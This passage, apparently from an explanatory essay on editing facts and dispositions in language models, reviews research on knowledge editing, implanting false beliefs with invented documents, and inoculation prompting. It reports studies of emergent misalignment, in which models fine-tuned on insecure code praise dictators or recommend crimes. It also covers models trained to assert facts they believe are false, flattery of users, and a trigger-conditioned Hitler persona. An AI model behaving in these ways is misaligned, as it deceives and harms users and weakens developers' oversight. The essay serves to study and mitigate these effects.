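This measure counts every departure from the truth as damage. But if Lyon were France's capital, some nearby answers should change, such as the city where the French government sits. A few of the errors may therefore be correct consequences of a false premise, though this seems unlikely for facts five links away. Zhang and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model to keep its original outputs on a small set of popular facts. This protects the answers, but it could also block a change that should follow from an edit, as with the woman's occupation.

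Other research looks inside the network to explain which facts an edit disturbs. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes side effects mainly to correlations between internal representations, which can differ from what people consider related. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) measured the overlap between the representations of 11,427 facts. This overlap was a better predictor of which facts an edit would disturb than an earlier measure based on gradients, with a rank correlation 62% higher on average. A developer could use such a measure to choose which facts to check after an edit, but not to determine which changes were wanted.

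### Beliefs implanted with documents

Another way to change a belief is to train the model on many invented documents that take the new fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used this fact when writing software for an oven, discussing safety in commercial kitchens, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

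Models trained on documents containing a new fact usually applied it to related questions. AlphaEdit, a leading method that edits weights directly, often changed one aspect of a fact but not its consequences. Models given the fact in the prompt also applied it to related questions, but they tended to abandon it when challenged. Beliefs implanted with documents mostly survived challenges, except for blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

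The documents work partly because they specify consequences that a short edit leaves open. For example, an edit stating only that gravity follows an inverse cube law leaves open whether the length of a year changes or something else keeps it the same. Slocum and colleagues began each set of documents with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. The writer of this description can settle such questions, and so decides where the effects of the edit should stop.

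Without precautions, a model trained on invented documents also brought up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions, so Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data and marked the invented documents with a tag. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated text reduces the bias towards the implanted content in a model's representations but affects how well the model adopts the false fact.

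Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a model with 8 billion parameters became worse at telling real things from invented ones after training on documents about a single false fact. They instead trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They wanted the model to treat any fact in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions about facts outside the training data, this model acted on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model.

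This model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones. It also nearly matched the models trained on a single fact when reasoning about causes or making estimates, though it gave in more easily when challenged. Because the fact is in the prompt, the developer can remove it without retraining the model.

### Confidence and reversal

The probability a model gives to an edited fact determines how much the probabilities of its consequences should change. If an edit raises the probability of the law school only to 0.60, Jeffrey's rule lowers the probability that the woman is a producer to 0.25, not 0.05. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and three editing methods, comparing the probabilities that edited models gave their answers with how often those answers matched the edit. With the two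 methods that reliably changed the answers, accuracy on paraphrased questions usually rose by more than the probabilities did, which left the models underconfident.

Their explanation is that an edit counts as successful once the new answer is more probable than any other, so nothing pushes its probability higher. Preference training tended to have the opposite effect, and in some models the two errors partly cancelled. However, these tests count an answer as correct if it matches the edit, such as Leonardo DiCaprio being a citizen of Syria. They therefore measure whether a model's confidence matches how reliably the edit worked, not whether it matches the evidence for the new fact.

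Hase and colleagues point out that a model can also express confidence in words. It could assign an answer a probability of 0.80, or it could always write the answer followed by "I am 80% sure". An edit that changes the probability may leave the stated confidence unchanged.

*On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing* (Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori, 2026) tested whether a second edit can undo the first. For example, one edit changed a model's answer about an actress's native language from French to English, and a second edit aimed to restore French. With ROME, a widely used editing method, the model again preferred the original answer in 99.9% of cases.

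Reversing the edit partly restored performance on similar questions about other people. The smaller of two models preferred the right answer on 75.6% of these questions after the first edit and 78.4% after the reversal. The larger model improved from 79.0% to 83.9%. Not all the remaining errors are lasting damage, because unedited models also make mistakes on such questions. One scored 89% in tests by Liu and colleagues.

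These scores record only which of two answers is more probable, so a model that gave French a probability of 0.60 before the edits and 0.99 after the reversal would count as fully restored. In about 0.4% of cases with the smaller model, ROME also severely damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Restoring a saved copy of the original weights is safer, but it also discards any later training.

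### Are a model's facts too loosely organised?

One reply to all these results is that an edit has no correct set of consequences, because a language model doesn't have a single, organised set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues take this possibility seriously. A model trained on the work of many authors may imitate whichever author suits the context, so it would be unclear whose belief an edit changes. Or the model may be more like a database, whose maintainers are responsible for keeping its entries consistent.

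Models seem to be organised well enough for many consequences of an edit to follow, though not reliably. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Still, the same training method produced changes that extended to budget estimates and computer code. The probabilities that Dies and colleagues read from models' activations were also close to coherent.

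The reply also fails to distinguish what a model will do from what it ought to do. If a town has a new mayor, "the mayor's husband" refers to someone else, whether or not the model has beliefs. A database that got this wrong would also mislead its users. Where an edit leaves the consequences open, as with the prime minister's new address, the request lacks information that even a perfectly coherent agent would need.

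Even then, a developer can check whether the model's answers are consistent. After editing the woman's school, the developer could ask how likely she is to be a producer, both outright and supposing she attended each school. If the conditional answers are still 0.60 and 0.02 but the outright answer is 0.57, the model does not reflect a consequence of the edit. The developer can discover this without having decided beforehand that the two facts were related.

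## Whether the same rule suits dispositions

A model is mistaken if it still names the old mayor after a new one is elected. A chatbot's habit of ending its answers with "Happy to help" can't be mistaken in this way because a habit is neither true nor false, though the people who build and use the chatbot may or may not want it.

The main argument for fixed ratios, that nobody should change them without evidence, is weaker for dispositions. Suppose a developer bans "Happy to help" and decides that "Good luck" should now be more common than "Any questions?", reversing their old order. The developer needs no evidence for this because the old probabilities weren't estimates of anything, so keeping a disposition's ratios is a design choice.

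Keeping the old ratios can still be sensible, because they come from a model that people have already tested, and an unrequested change may cause problems that no one has checked for. This is the practical reason for the KL penalty in preference training. But a developer who has a better ratio in mind has no reason to keep the old one.

The counterargument is that a model's habits are connected. How a chatbot answers may depend on its picture of its situation and of what sort of assistant it is. If training on one habit changes that picture, it will change other habits too. One behaviour is then evidence about another, so the questions about screening off and partitions apply again.

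### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, ask whether a language model can be irrational. A toaster can't be, because it is arational, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms apply and the person breaks them.

Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on what a model's internal states are for. A belief is defective if it is false, but imagining something false is not a defect. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text serve their purpose if they help it predict, and the text it learns from contains contradictions. If such a model gives high probability to both a claim and its negation, it may simply have learned its data well. They conclude that these models are generally arational.

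Once a model is trained for truthfulness, its internal states have to track what is true, so the usual arguments for coherence apply to them. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 both to a claim and to its negation. Whichever is true, its total squared error is 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. If it gave each a probability of 0.5, the total would be only 0.50 in either case.

These norms concern beliefs held at one time. Hofweber and colleagues don't think that norms for updating apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. They regard an edit as something a developer does to a model, not as the model's response to reasons, but they think the model's beliefs should be coherent afterwards.

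Coherence doesn't favour fixed ratios. Probabilities of 0.60 for ship and 0.40 for truck are coherent, and so are 0.10 and 0.90. Coherence also doesn't determine which of several clashing probabilities the developer should change. But the developer has evidence, or at least a reason for the edit, so norms for updating can still guide the choice.

Hofweber and colleagues leave desires and intentions for later work, but their definition of a model's confidence in a claim helps to separate beliefs from dispositions. Ask the model whether the claim is true, and add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes and all the ways it could say no. Then

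confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The model's confidence is its probability of saying yes, renormalised after removing evasive answers. Suppose a model says yes with probability 0.72, says no with probability 0.08 and evades the question with probability 0.20. Its confidence is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. If preference training raises evasion to 0.90 but keeps the ratio of yes to no, the model says yes with probability 0.09 and no with probability 0.01, and its confidence is still 0.90. A developer who wants to change only whether the model answers therefore has a good reason to keep that ratio fixed. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the definition fails for a model that answers contrary to what it believes.

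### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on thousands of coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes praising dictators or recommending crimes. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of these models' answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

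*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original study. One used the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control included the insecure code, that code alone can't explain the effect.

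*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an explanation. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people and characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the paper's formal statement, the language model has a probability distribution over possible Assistants, and each training example is evidence about which one is right. Training on an example raises the probability of the characters who would have given the answer it contains.

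Invented numbers can illustrate how this could work. Suppose the Assistant is malicious with probability 0.01 and well-meaning with probability 0.99. A malicious Assistant writes insecure code unasked with probability 0.5, and a well-meaning one does so by accident with probability 0.01. One example of such code multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by 50, which raises the probability to 0.34. If a malicious Assistant gives harmful advice half the time and a well-meaning one never does, the probability of harmful advice on unrelated questions rises from 0.5% to 17%. But if a teacher has asked for the code, both would write it, so the probabilities don't change.

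This is a Jeffrey update whose cells are characters, much like the earlier one on the journalist's reliability.

Anthropic takes a similar view of its Claude models in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who Claude is. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person. Anthropic presents this as its current understanding and as a reason to prefer explained values to unexplained rules.

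Even if a model draws the right conclusion from its training examples, the developer doesn't have to accept the result. Insecure code may be good evidence of malice, but the developer didn't want a malicious assistant. The developer chooses which behaviour to train for, and the links between behaviours affect what else changes during training.

### What carries the change to other questions

Nadaf calls this explanation the inference account and contrasts it with an accumulation account. In the accumulation account, training on bad code happens to change weights that also govern other behaviour, and the model infers nothing about its role.

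To test them, he ran a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious. From the difference in the model's activations, he extracted a small set of directions associated with the speaker's character. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

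This is good evidence that the effect works through a representation of character already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that behaviour spread. Nadaf's own runs on insecure code also did not reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the ordinary version.

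Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and adjusting single features could produce misalignment or largely remove it. They traced these features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs with the same content did. This makes sense if training examples count as evidence about the Assistant, because a story about a villain is usually not evidence of how an assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that traits can pass to the Assistant from human characters in stories, and its full title specifies characters the assistant resembles.

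Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil character. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only told to play an evil character did not show this pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

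These results count against a complete change of character. Marks and colleagues don't propose one, since they hold that the context of a conversation also affects which Assistant appears. But their account is flexible enough to explain both misalignment that spreads everywhere and misalignment that stays near the training data, so neither result tests it well. The distance measure gives a definite prediction before training, and a developer can use it to choose which prompts to check.

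Either way, it is hard to keep a narrow change from affecting other behavior. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for models that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples.

### Saying what the model doesn't believe

Editing a fact can also change dispositions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong answers to harmless questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. With mathematics as the training topic, misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60%. The fine-tuned model wrote wrong answers, but on multiple-choice questions it still assigned higher probability to the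 true answers.

They then changed single facts about recent events, using two kinds of training data. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training on the model's answers. For 11 of 12 facts, the second kind of data caused less misalignment than the first. Within the first kind, misalignment rose with how strongly a probe indicated that the model still believed the true fact, with a correlation of 0.96 excluding one outlier about Pluto.

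The two kinds of data also differed in wording, so belief may not be the whole explanation. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to care about more than the edited answer. An edit that changes what a model says but leaves its other probabilities favouring the old fact may teach it to say things it believes are false. Slocum and colleagues' invented documents supply a coherent background of the second kind. A standard content filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, so ordinary safety checks would not have revealed the problem.

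### Training with an instruction that asks for the trait

The educational control suggests a way to limit the spread. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model learned to answer in English, with capitals much of the time. In another test, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code.

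The method works by choosing which conditional probability training changes. Since every example contains the instruction, training directly raises the probability of Spanish given the instruction, which was already high. The probability of Spanish without the instruction changes only as far as the lesson carries over. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, give a rough formula for this:

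change without the instruction = k · (level in the training data − original level with the instruction)

Here k measures how well the lesson carries over. In a small test of eight traits, it was usually close to 1.

Suppose k is 0.9 and every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals. If the original model answers in Spanish 95% of the time when told to, training raises the rate of Spanish answers without the instruction by 0.9 × (100 − 95), or 4.5 percentage points. The instruction doesn't make the model use capitals, so the rate of capitalized answers rises by 0.9 × (100 − 0), or 90 points. The formula also implies that a good instruction already produces the unwanted trait before training. In four of five settings, instructions that were better at producing the trait also tended to inoculate better. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions in the first place.

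Traits that tend to occur together are harder to separate. When Wichers and colleagues tried to teach empathy but not playfulness, asking for playful answers during training blocked both, apparently because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. The instruction had already raised empathy, which left less for training to add.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model still shows the trait when given the inoculation instruction, and other instructions may also bring it out, even if the developer didn't intend them to. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that makes it adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. They inoculated it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and in nine of ten training runs the persona almost disappeared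 when the instruction was absent. With the instruction present, the rate was nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back in some runs, and so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

The developer wanted to partition prompts into two cells, those with the instruction and those without it. The network's first cell seems to also include many prompts that only resemble the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this, because the prompts that revived a suppressed behaviour most strongly were also closest to the inoculation context in the model's activations. The educational control has the same weakness. 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when the prompt resembled the training requests, though GPT-4o showed almost no effect.

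Replacing an ordinary instruction with a learned artificial label doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special quarantine token in the training prompts. Mentioning quarantine in a test prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and prompts that negated the instruction often had a similar effect.

Training a model on its own answers somewhat reduces the misalignment that spreads to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that asked for false answers. Repeating that instruction later made about 22% of replies to unrelated questions misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, similar or opposite instructions had no observed effect.

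Inoculation also depends on finding the unwanted examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which adds the instruction to only part of the data, missing some unwanted examples increased leakage of the trait at every error rate tested. Each missed example raises the probability of the trait without the instruction, which the developer was trying to keep fixed.

### A banned phrase and a flattering answer

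Suppose a chatbot ends 40% of its answers with "Happy to help", 30% with "Any questions?", 20% with "Good luck" and 10% with nothing. Another company claims the first phrase as a trademark, so the developer blocks it. Renormalising gives the other three endings 50%, 33% and 17%. The complaint was about one phrase and gives no reason to think the chatbot uses the others in the wrong proportions. If the developer dislikes the new percentages, it can easily change them, and nobody is misled in the meantime.

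Suppose a user asks the chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the chatbot answers, "This is brilliant." A reviewer asks the developer to remove that answer.

| Answer | Before | One answer deleted | All flattery reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This is brilliant" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |
| "One of the best plans I've read" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| "Very promising" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
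| "It has a serious flaw" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

Deleting one answer and keeping the other ratios only reduces flattery from 90% to 80%. It also doesn't change the answers given to a user who asks about a poem or an essay. The reviewer objected to the answer because it was flattering, and the same objection applies to the next two. The last column groups all the flattering answers into one cell and lowers its total to 0.09, which changes the ratio of flattery to criticism from 9:1 to about 1:10.

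To make the same change for every question, the developer needs a way to recognise flattery in answers nobody has listed. Training on varied examples of honest criticism might teach the model to be candid in general, for the same reason that training on insecure code can make it broadly malicious. Training only against "This is brilliant" gives weaker evidence of candour, because an assistant that merely avoids those words fits the training just as well.

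A wrong description of the trait can leave most of it in place. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant praised the user and agreed. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Inoculating with instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, but in most cases the model agreed with wrong answers at least as often as before. A developer who measured only praise would have counted these instructions as a success. Instructions that presented the user's solution as correct usually worked better, though small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a later method that replaces the instruction with a learned label, which did worse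 on this task than another form of inoculation.
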